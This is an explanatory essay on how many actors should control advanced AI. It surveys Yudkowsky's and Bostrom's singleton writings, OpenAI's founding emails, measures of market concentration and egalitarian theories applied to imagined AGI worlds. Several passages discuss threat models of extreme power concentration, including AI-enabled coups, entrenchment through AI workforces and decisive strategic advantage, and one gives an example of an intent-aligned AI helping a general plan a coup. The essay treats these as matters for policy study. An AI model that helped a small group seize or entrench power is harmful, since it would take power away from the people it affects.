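# Equality and the concentration of control over advanced AI

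## One AGI or many: terms and origins of the question

A disputed question in ethics and public policy is how many people, companies or governments should control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who value equality tend to want control spread widely. Some people who fear a catastrophe want only a few to have control, while others regard those few as a likely cause of catastrophe. Two papers from the mid-2000s set out much of the question before such systems existed, and the founding of the company OpenAI in 2015 made it a practical matter.

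### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A system that could do the work of the staff of a law firm, a software company and a physics department would count, but a chess program would not, however well it played. Some definitions are narrower. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ties the threshold to the labour market.

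Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An example would be a system that could answer research questions in a week that would take the best laboratories decades. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. A system designs a better successor, the successor does the same work faster, and the cycle repeats. People disagree about whether this would turn a small lead into a large one.

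A controller is a person or group whose instructions a powerful AI system follows. A system has intent alignment if it does what its controllers want, whatever that is. For example, a system with perfect intent alignment to a general would help that general plan a coup if asked. Writers on AI also use "alignment" more loosely, for AI that pursues good ends. When the controllers' ends are bad, a system cannot be aligned in both senses.

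The remaining terms describe how power is distributed among actors. A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive AI power and multipolar if several rivals do. A world in which three companies have systems of similar strength is multipolar, even if each company runs millions of copies of its system. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A state would have one if its AI could disable every rival's weapons before the rivals could respond, but a company would not have one just by selling the best chatbot. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whether a person, a government or an AI.

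### Origins

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) considers what a small project should have a superintelligence do if it builds one before anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an early AI safety research organisation, proposed that the system should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agree. How to combine the wishes of billions of people is a separate problem.

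Yudkowsky gave seven motives for the proposal, three of which concern control. He wanted to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind", because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first design. He tested this idea by imagining a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are capable, cautious and sincerely afraid of making a mistake, and asking what an outsider would advise them, knowing that they would ignore any advice that favoured the outsider's own side. Yudkowsky thought that he should follow the same advice himself. Finally, he wanted humankind to remain in charge of its own destiny and never to hand it to "an external god".

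So the proposal called for a single very powerful system but refused to give its makers special privileges. Yudkowsky admitted that this refusal could not be complete, since the programmers still choose the starting point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the plan to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AGI with complicated goals.

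Such a system might create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. It could even have no ruler, as with a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents accept it. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may elect the people who decide. The term therefore doesn't specify how many people have a say in the top agency's decisions.

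What all singletons have in common, on Bostrom's account, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. He named four that might be insoluble without one:

- arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
- a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources found there, an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts in the absence of a singleton;
- extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources;
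- evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a dystopia.

Inequality is thus one of the reasons given for a singleton. Bostrom saw that the privileged group in such a scenario might itself become a singleton, but he thought that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

The main danger, Bostrom wrote, is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." When a single state today adopts a ruinous system, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people may leave, technology comes in from abroad, and better societies serve as models for reform or revolution. Bostrom pointed out that none of these protections would operate inside a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep up a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard. Other drawbacks he listed were extra bureaucracy and the risk of conflict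 if one nation tried to impose a singleton on others that still had significant power. A singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might also last for ever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions, but he called the question open.

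Ten years later, people with the money to act on this worry shared it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Google owned DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory. In a 2016 email, Musk expressed fear that DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would win (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*).

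Altman and Musk became the co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit whose backers committed $1 billion. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. It also declared that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence reads that way on the company's site today, but the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch ends with "as is possible safely", as does the version in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) a day later. The longer version lets safety limit how far AI should spread. By the time it had a staff of 60, OpenAI described its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the *benefits* of AGI widely and evenly, which does not require that many people hold the technology.

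In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which published the emails, Musk demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and to be chief executive. Musk's email of 13 September 2017 is partly milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly", and he wanted about a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of some sixteen people.

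A week later two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They said OpenAI's aim was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create such a dictatorship, and for the same reason they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they objected that the structure still left that path open, and they doubted that his intention would last. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after the email went out. He left OpenAI in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

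OpenAI released these emails while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and it chose which ones to show and how to frame them. They are good evidence of what the founders wrote to one another but weaker evidence of who was right. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed this concern by committing the company to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The company did not define "unduly". Another clause could reduce the number of competing projects. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

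In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) returned to the language of 2015. He wrote that either "a small handful of companies" will hold power through superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI aims to put truly general AI into as many hands as possible. He called for democratic processes and "egalitarian principles" in the key decisions about AI, but also foresaw periods in which OpenAI might have to trade some of its users' freedom for society's resilience.

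### The leading developers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models, and the differences between them are small. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, with overlapping margins of error. A month later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-point gap equals three to four months of progress.

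Leads do not last at this pace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on its release in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* places it 65th of 248 on a later version of the list, where it scores 152 and the top model scores 173.

Behind these companies come the developers of open-weight models. To release a model with open weights is to publish its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. The strongest such models are Chinese, among them Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Estimates of how far they trail depend on the measure:

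| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
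| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The figures for October of both years come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The highest estimate, in *How far behind are open models?*, is based on tests whose questions are not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. Even the May figure is uncertain, because at 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would mean a lag of nearly seven months, not four. A lag of between four and ten months fits all the estimates made in 2026.

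All these comparisons leave out models that the public cannot use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far stronger than the ones they sell, and that many of their employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The public rankings therefore show how close the companies' products are, but they are much weaker evidence of how close the companies' best models are. Open-weight models must also lag further behind the strongest existing systems than the table suggests.

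The world of December 2026 is thus multipolar, with a handful of companies at the front. Whether it should stay that way, move towards a single controller or spread the technology much more widely depends on two questions. The first is which of these outcomes an egalitarian should favour, given that people can be equal or unequal in income, access to AI, power and standing. The second is whether concentrated control over advanced AI itself creates catastrophic risk. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone may believe that equality requires many controllers and still think that having many is too dangerous, and someone who cares little about equality may still fear a single controller most.

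## Concentration of control: what is concentrated and how to measure it

People who ask whether there should be one AGI or many may have any of five numbers in mind:

- how many AI systems exist;
- how many organisations develop them;
- how many controllers they have;
- how many people have access to them;
- how many people benefit from them.

The numbers of developers, users and systems can differ greatly for the same technology. OpenAI is one developer with around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and hardly any of those users has a say in how the company trains its models. The number of systems is ambiguous, because a company that runs a million copies of one model could count as having one system or a million.

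Access does not guarantee benefit either. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic gain. Conversely, a government could keep a system to itself and share the proceeds with everyone.

No count shows whether the power is checked, meaning that someone else can block or punish what a controller does, or whether anyone can take it back. Power can have one of these properties without the other. A party with a large majority in parliament can pass almost any law it likes but may lose office at the next election. A judge appointed for life is very hard to remove, but higher courts can overturn the judge's rulings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such properties as decisive. It argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it is automatically safe, and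 that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail.

### Four cases

When one company licenses a single model to thousands of firms, access is wide and the gains may be too, but all the firms depend on one system and one developer. Anthropic sells its model Claude in this way. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a ranking in which Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the firms that build on Claude, and the firms' instructions over those of users. The ranking is part of a document that, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, directly shapes how the model behaves. Each firm therefore controls its own product within limits that Anthropic sets and can change for everybody. Customers can leave for a competitor, but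 they have few other checks on the company. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* complains that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no protection and no way to object if it doesn't.

If millions of AI copies obey one executive, control is as concentrated as it can be, despite the number of systems. A human workforce of that size would have been a check on the executive. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade an AI workforce. Hadshar also warns that access to AI may narrow inside organisations, as AI replaces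 employees and managers restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people. Five competing companies could then have only five people controlling their AI, and others would benefit only if those five chose to share.

A third possibility is that rival companies all depend on one government. Customers have a real choice among several developers and their systems. But if the government can order all the companies to do the same thing, or take over their systems, the number of controllers can quickly fall to one. How easily the government could do this depends on its courts and legislature, so competition among the companies is no substitute for checks on the government. The present industry is close to this situation, but with two governments instead of one. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that Chinese organisations released 79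 of the 164 frontier models in a 2025 sample and American organisations released 68.

Finally, several states could run one international project, with one system and one developer but shared control. If every member has a veto, the members check one another more strongly than rival companies do. If one member can outvote all the others, control is only formally shared. The location of the data centres also matters, because a state that hosts them might seize them and ignore the vote. How many people have access, and how many benefit, would depend on what the members agreed.

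### Definitions of extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs adapt their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber. It is an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts:

- acquisition: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe;
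- disempowerment: the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people;
- entrenchment: the new order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Stead and Hobbs list ways each part might come about. A group could acquire power through better models, through more chips, or by adding AI to something it already has, such as a security service. It could disempower people through a coup, the loss of income from work, automated surveillance or control of information. Its position could become entrenched because rulers no longer need officials, soldiers and workers who might refuse to cooperate.

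Hadshar has a simpler definition, in which power is extremely concentrated when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, similarly describes a small group that gains "durable control over the lives of everyone else".

Seizing a single institution is not enough for extreme concentration in Hadshar's sense, since no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of the important decisions. The power must also be held by humans. This distinguishes extreme concentration from gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence to AI systems without anyone having planned it, and which could end with no human in charge. Hadshar concedes that many scenarios would involve some of both. Extreme concentration could come about deliberately, as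 in a coup, or through economic forces that nobody directs.

The definitions classify some cases differently. A clique that made every important decision for five years and then fell would meet Hadshar's definition but not that of Stead and Hobbs, which requires entrenchment. An empire that permanently subjugated 60 per cent of humanity while a free rival survived would meet theirs but not Hadshar's, because the rival would still be making important decisions. Stead and Hobbs exclude a group that could overrule everyone but never does, because they hold that the group must exercise its power to cause harm. Hadshar sometimes writes of people who have "the power to make all of the important decisions", which seems to include such a group. People who object to being at another's mercy, even if they are treated kindly, will prefer that wording.

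Both definitions cover people who are comfortable but have no say. Hadshar thinks AI might make most people better off than the richest are today while leaving them politically powerless. In an interview about the article, 80,000 Hours presented a scenario in which candidates still compete for votes by offering material rewards, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Someone looking only at incomes and election results would see nothing unusual.

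Neither definition includes a numerical measure. *PowerBench* (2026) cites the three parts that Stead and Hobbs set out, but it measures only how much a language model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks and in which language.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each holder's share of the total and add up the squares:

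H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, is 1 if one holder has everything and 1/n if n holders have equal shares. Its reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same index.

If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If the first two companies act together, the shares become 80 and 20 per cent. The index rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and the effective number falls to about 1.5. American competition authorities regard a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18 (they multiply it by 10,000 and write 1,800), which is equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

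The same calculation works on Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had 28 per cent of their combined total, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10. That gives an index of about 0.22 and an effective number of 4.5, out of a possible five. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be well above or well below OpenAI's.

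Other ways of counting give very different results. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as supply deals and investments, from more than 13,000 public documents. The formula above gives the effective numbers for Akimitsu's indices and Epoch AI's estimates.

| What the holders have shares of | Source | Index | Effective number |
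|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships involving AI models, 2022–2026 | Cen and colleagues | 0.036 | 28 |
| Frontier models produced in 2025, by developer | Akimitsu | 0.049 | 20 |
| Use of models on the platform OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Compute used by five developers, December 2025 | Epoch AI | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Frontier models produced in 2026 up to July, by country | Akimitsu | 0.55 | 1.8 |
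| Advanced chip packaging | Akimitsu | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Akimitsu | 1.00 | 1 |

These figures can support both the view that AI is dangerously concentrated and the view that it is highly competitive. Several of them are also weak. The OpenRouter data covers use on only one platform, and the country figure for 2026 rests on only 23 models. Cen and colleagues count relationships without regard to their size, and expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

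### What the index leaves out

Power often depends on a threshold, but the index changes smoothly. Suppose three states run an international project and decide by a majority of votes. The Shapley–Shubik index, which *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews, measures each state's share of voting power. The three states could join a coalition in six different orders, and a state's share is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

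| Votes (%) | Herfindahl index of votes | Effective number | Shares of voting power | Effective number by voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 31, 20 | 0.376 | 2.7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 0.380 | 2.6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2 |
| 51, 29, 20 | 0.384 | 2.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The largest state has no more power than the smallest when it holds 49 per cent of the votes, because any two of the three states can outvote the third, but with 51 per cent it decides everything. The index of votes is nearly the same in both cases. The last column applies the Herfindahl formula to shares of voting power instead of shares of votes, an approach that *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) develops with a different power index.

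That repair works for votes because the rules set the threshold, but no rule sets the share of compute or of military AI at which one actor can coerce the rest. A decisive strategic advantage might require 90 per cent if defence is easy, or 40 per cent if a surprise attack can disable every rival.

These measures also omit dependence. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates look like nearly equal holders of compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These owners rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which does about 90 per cent of advanced chip packaging, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.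 In Cen and colleagues' data, Google has the most links of any organisation, but TSMC ranks as the furthest upstream supplier.

A supplier can matter even if buyers spend little on its product. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu argues that a steep rise in gallium's price would hardly affect chip prices, but that a cut-off could stop production. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. But a large market share does not always bring power. Akimitsu notes that a dominant seller may be unable to raise its prices if newcomers can enter easily or if the buyer is also powerful.

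Control can also run through chains of ownership, in which one company holds a stake in a second, which holds a stake in a third. A study cited by Abeltino and colleagues traced such chains among transnational corporations and found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6 per cent of the total, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the corporations' operating revenue. An index that counted only direct holdings would show much less concentration.

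The index can also be the same whether competitors could close a lead in a few months or never, because the shares might be 50, 30 and 20 per cent in both cases.

All these calculations assume that the shares are known. If the two largest companies in the example have a secret agreement, outsiders will calculate 2.6 effective holders when the true number is 1.5. An index of public use also leaves out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. Published records of business deals are also limited. About 80 per cent of the relationships in Cen and colleagues' data appear in only one document, and private deals do not appear at all.

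## Equality of shares, access, power and standing

Measuring the concentration of power does not show what, if anything, is wrong with it. People who object to it in the name of equality may have in mind shares of income and wealth, access to AI, political power, or standing, which is how people rank relative to one another. Someone can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. An essay from the Social Science Research Council gives the example of coverture, the legal doctrine that put a wife under her husband's authority. A woman who married into wealth could be held in higher esteem than workers and still have no power in relation to her husband.

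### Shares

Distributive equality is equality in what people have, such as income, resources or welfare. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) distinguished two ways of valuing it. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually justice, and object to an inequality only if someone has done wrong. If a gust of wind leaves some people with more goods than others, a telic egalitarian has a reason to even out their shares, but a deontic egalitarian may not.

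This difference could become important after AGI. On one deontic view that Parfit describes, people who cooperate to produce goods should get equal shares of them, and people who cannot contribute have no claim. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would have no claim on this view. Some deontic views also apply only within one community, and on those views a country that built AGI would owe the rest of the world nothing.

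People may also value equality for its effects. Parfit says that inequality can cause conflict and envy and put some people in the power of others. To set such effects aside, he imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. Anyone who prefers 140 for all because it is more equal, despite the lower average, must think that inequality is bad in itself.

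It is possible to prefer 140 for all without caring about equality. On what Parfit called the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising half the world from 100 to 140 can then be worth more than the 60 units that each person in the other half loses, if the priority is strong enough. The value of an outcome is a sum over all the people in it:

V = w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)

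Here xᵢ is the welfare of person i, and the function w rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. The formula doesn't compare one person with another. Larry Temkin therefore denies, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, that the priority view is a form of egalitarianism, except as a means to equality. The priority view permits a vast increase in inequality for a slight gain to the worst off.

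The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected economic equality as a basic aim. In 1987 he proposed the doctrine of sufficiency, which requires that everyone have enough and treats gaps above that level as unimportant in themselves. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces a large literature back to this proposal, including a recent view that combines sufficiency with relational equality. Which inequalities the doctrine accepts depends on how much counts as enough. If AGI made everyone as rich as today's millionaires, a sufficientarian would probably not object to the size of a trillionaire's fortune.

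### Access

Equal access is a form of equal opportunity, in which everyone can use the same AI and is responsible for what they make of it. It fits what Elizabeth Anderson calls luck egalitarianism in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), whose supporters would compensate people for undeserved bad luck but accept the inequalities that result from adults' voluntary choices. Anderson objects to any theory that guarantees only a fair start, because law-abiding people could later lose goods they need throughout their lives. Under such a theory, someone who had equal access to AGI on the first day and lost everything in a bad investment on the second would have no further claim.

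Access to the same model does not make people equally capable, because someone who can afford to run a thousand AI agents has an advantage over someone who can run only one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) asks whether such gaps should be tolerated, as unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers is today, or held to stricter standards because agents can multiply and act on their own. It leaves the question open, but notes that enforcing equality by capping agents' power could hold back innovation, and that redistributing compute could take it away from large projects that benefit society.

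### Political power and standing

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians misunderstand the point of equality. Egalitarian movements have historically opposed hierarchies in which people of higher rank could exclude, exploit or command those below them. Her alternative is relational equality, in which no one ranks above or is subject to anyone else. On her account, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. Equals also "do not live at the mercy of others' wills".

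Distribution matters to Anderson as far as it supports relations of equality. She holds that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part in society as equal citizens. Playing cards well is not one of these, so the state does not owe people card lessons. It might owe them access to AI if they could not find work or deal with the authorities without it. The reason for giving help also matters, because a state that compensates people for inferior talents tells them that they are inferior. A payment to people whose skills AI had made worthless would be open to this objection if they had to prove their uselessness to get it, but not if they could claim it as citizens.

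In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that neither freedom nor fair distribution can explain familiar ideas such as the case for democracy, and that people have a separate claim against being set below others. According to Daniel Sharp's review, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023), Kolodny holds that a difference in power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is narrow or if people can escape it without sacrifice. State power meets neither condition, so it needs other safeguards. Officials should have no more discretion than impersonal reasons justify, and everyone subject to their power should have an equal opportunity to influence how they use it. Kolodny would also limit inequality of wealth, because money buys influence.

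Sharp objects that Kolodny never says which human interest the claim against inferiority protects, whereas the claim to a better life rests on an obvious one. *Democracy and Social Equality* denies that unequal political power is itself a form of social inequality and argues that the two are at most contingently linked. Kolodny leaves open whether a society without hierarchy must be a representative democracy.

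Theorists also disagree about whether standing is a good that can be distributed. According to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), some liberals think it is, because anything valuable can in principle be divided and the shares compared. Iris Marion Young replied that respect is a relation between people and cannot be divided like a stock of goods. Axel Honneth reversed the liberal view by tracing economic injustice to failures of recognition. On the liberal view, a ruler could distribute standing along with money, but on Young's view the ruler could give people equal standing only by ceasing to rule over them.

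### Four worlds

These values lead to different choices about AGI. The worlds below are imaginary, and so are the welfare figures, which use units like Parfit's.

| World | Welfare | Average | Who can use AGI | Who has political power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous ruler: one AGI obeys one person | Everyone at 100 | 100 | The ruler | The ruler |
| Unequal market: several companies own AGIs | 90% of people at 60, 10% at 600 | 114 | Anyone who can pay | Mostly the rich |
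| World democracy: one AGI obeys an elected government | Half at 80, half at 110 | 95 | The government | All adults equally |
| Open access: everyone has an AGI | Even odds of everyone at 150 or, after a disaster, everyone at 10 | 80 (expected) | Everyone | Everyone equally |

Judged by the distribution of welfare alone, the generous ruler does better than the world democracy, because shares are more equal, the average is higher and the worst off have more. A utilitarian would choose the market, which has the highest average, but a modest priority for the worse off puts the ruler's world first. If w, the value of a person's welfare, is the square root of that welfare, the average value per person is 10 under the ruler, 9.7 in the democracy, 9.4 in the market and 7.7 with open access. A sufficientarian would rank the ruler, the market and the democracy equally if a welfare level of 50 is enough,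 but would accept only the ruler's world among those three if people need 90.

A relational egalitarian must reject the ruler's world, however generous the ruler is. The ruler owes nobody a justification and can at any time take back what people have received. None of Kolodny's safeguards is present, and the subjects have nowhere else to go. Even someone who values equal wealth only for its effects should be disappointed, because equal wealth here fails to keep people out of one another's power, which is one of its main benefits.

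The market is harder for a relational egalitarian to judge. If the law keeps money out of politics and customers can easily leave any company, someone at 60 might stand as an equal to someone at 600. Anderson does not ask for equal incomes, but she warns of societies in which property is so unequal that some adults live in "abject dependence on others". If most people's income came from the owners of a few AGIs, the market would create this kind of dependence.

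The democracy does best by relational standards, although it has only one AGI. But a vote is not enough to meet those standards. Sharp discusses the objection that a bondsman who chooses the next master together with a million others is still a bondsman, and that nobody is the social equal of an elected absolute monarch. A government that controlled the only AGI could easily become such a monarch, so the democracy meets relational standards only if elections recur, the government has little discretion and voters can actually remove it.

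Egalitarianism therefore does not settle the choice between one AGI and many, because egalitarians who agree about every fact can still disagree about what should be equal. Someone who cares about equal shares can prefer a single AGI under a generous ruler. Someone who cares about equal standing can prefer a single AGI under a democracy, or prefer a market with many AGIs to the generous ruler. Someone who cares about equal access will want everyone to have an AGI.

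### The levelling-down objection

After a disaster in the open-access world, everyone is at 10. In the market, even the poorest are at 60. Moving from the market to the ruined world would harm everyone, but on the telic view it would be an improvement in one way, because it would remove the inequality. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. One of his examples was blinding the sighted, which would make people more equal without helping the blind. Many people find it absurd to call that good in any respect.

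The objection also applies to choices made before any disaster. Suppose that restricted access would put a few trusted laboratories at 130 and everyone else at 110, while open access offers everyone an expected 80. Insisting on open access for the sake of equality alone would mean choosing a worse prospect for everybody, including the people whom the restriction shuts out. Whether wide access is that dangerous is an empirical question.

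The usual reply is that egalitarians hold other values too. Parfit's pluralist egalitarian, who cares about both equality and welfare, would rather have half the people at a welfare level of 199 and half at 200 than everyone at 150, because the inequality is trivial and the gain is large. The same person would choose 150 for everyone over half at 101 and half at 200. Temkin believes that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he would not blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He points out that pursuing justice, freedom or utility exclusively would also have terrible implications.

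Parfit (2012) thought this reply missed the point, because a moral theory can reach the right verdict overall and still make implausible claims about which facts count in favour of an outcome. Temkin rejects the principle behind the objection, that an outcome can be in some way worse only if it is worse for somebody. Suppose wicked people gain and end up better off than saints, who lose nothing. Many people would still say the outcome is in one way worse, because it is unjust. If they are right, inequality could also be bad without being bad for anyone. Those who are not persuaded can adopt a deontic view or the priority view, neither of which implies that a loss to some with no gain to others is in any way good.

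This makes little difference to judging a world with a 50 per cent chance of ruin, since Temkin and Parfit could both reject it. Pluralists are likely to disagree over smaller risks because, as Parfit admitted, they have no principled way to weigh equality against welfare and can only say that a particular decision seems right. One egalitarian might accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster for the sake of equal access, while another might refuse a 0.1 per cent chance.

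Destroying a fortune can leave no one better off, but reducing a ruler's power to everyone else's level gives the subjects independence, even if their incomes stay the same. This argument does not justify a world with open access to advanced AI, where everyone gains the power to ruin everyone else.

### Vast wealth and cheap generosity

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to avoid choosing among theories of equality. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those are now, and propose three criteria for the allocation of wealth and power:

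- universal benefit: everyone who is alive at the transition, or whom it could harm, gets some share of the gains;
- epsilon-magnanimity: society satisfies a wide range of values once it can do so with a minute fraction of its resources (epsilon is a mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity);
- continuity: institutions stay stable enough for people to make and keep agreements, and shifts in wealth and influence are no larger than necessary.

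Everyone would bear some of the danger from superintelligence, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness therefore requires that everyone also get a share of the benefits if it goes well, as compensation for that risk.

The argument for magnanimity depends on growth. Giving everyone $40,000 a year would have cost about $304 trillion at the 2018 population, several times world output. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, the same income would take only 5 per cent of output. A single state might also become so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life. Whether the state gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent, whereas today it may be most important to make people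 more generous.

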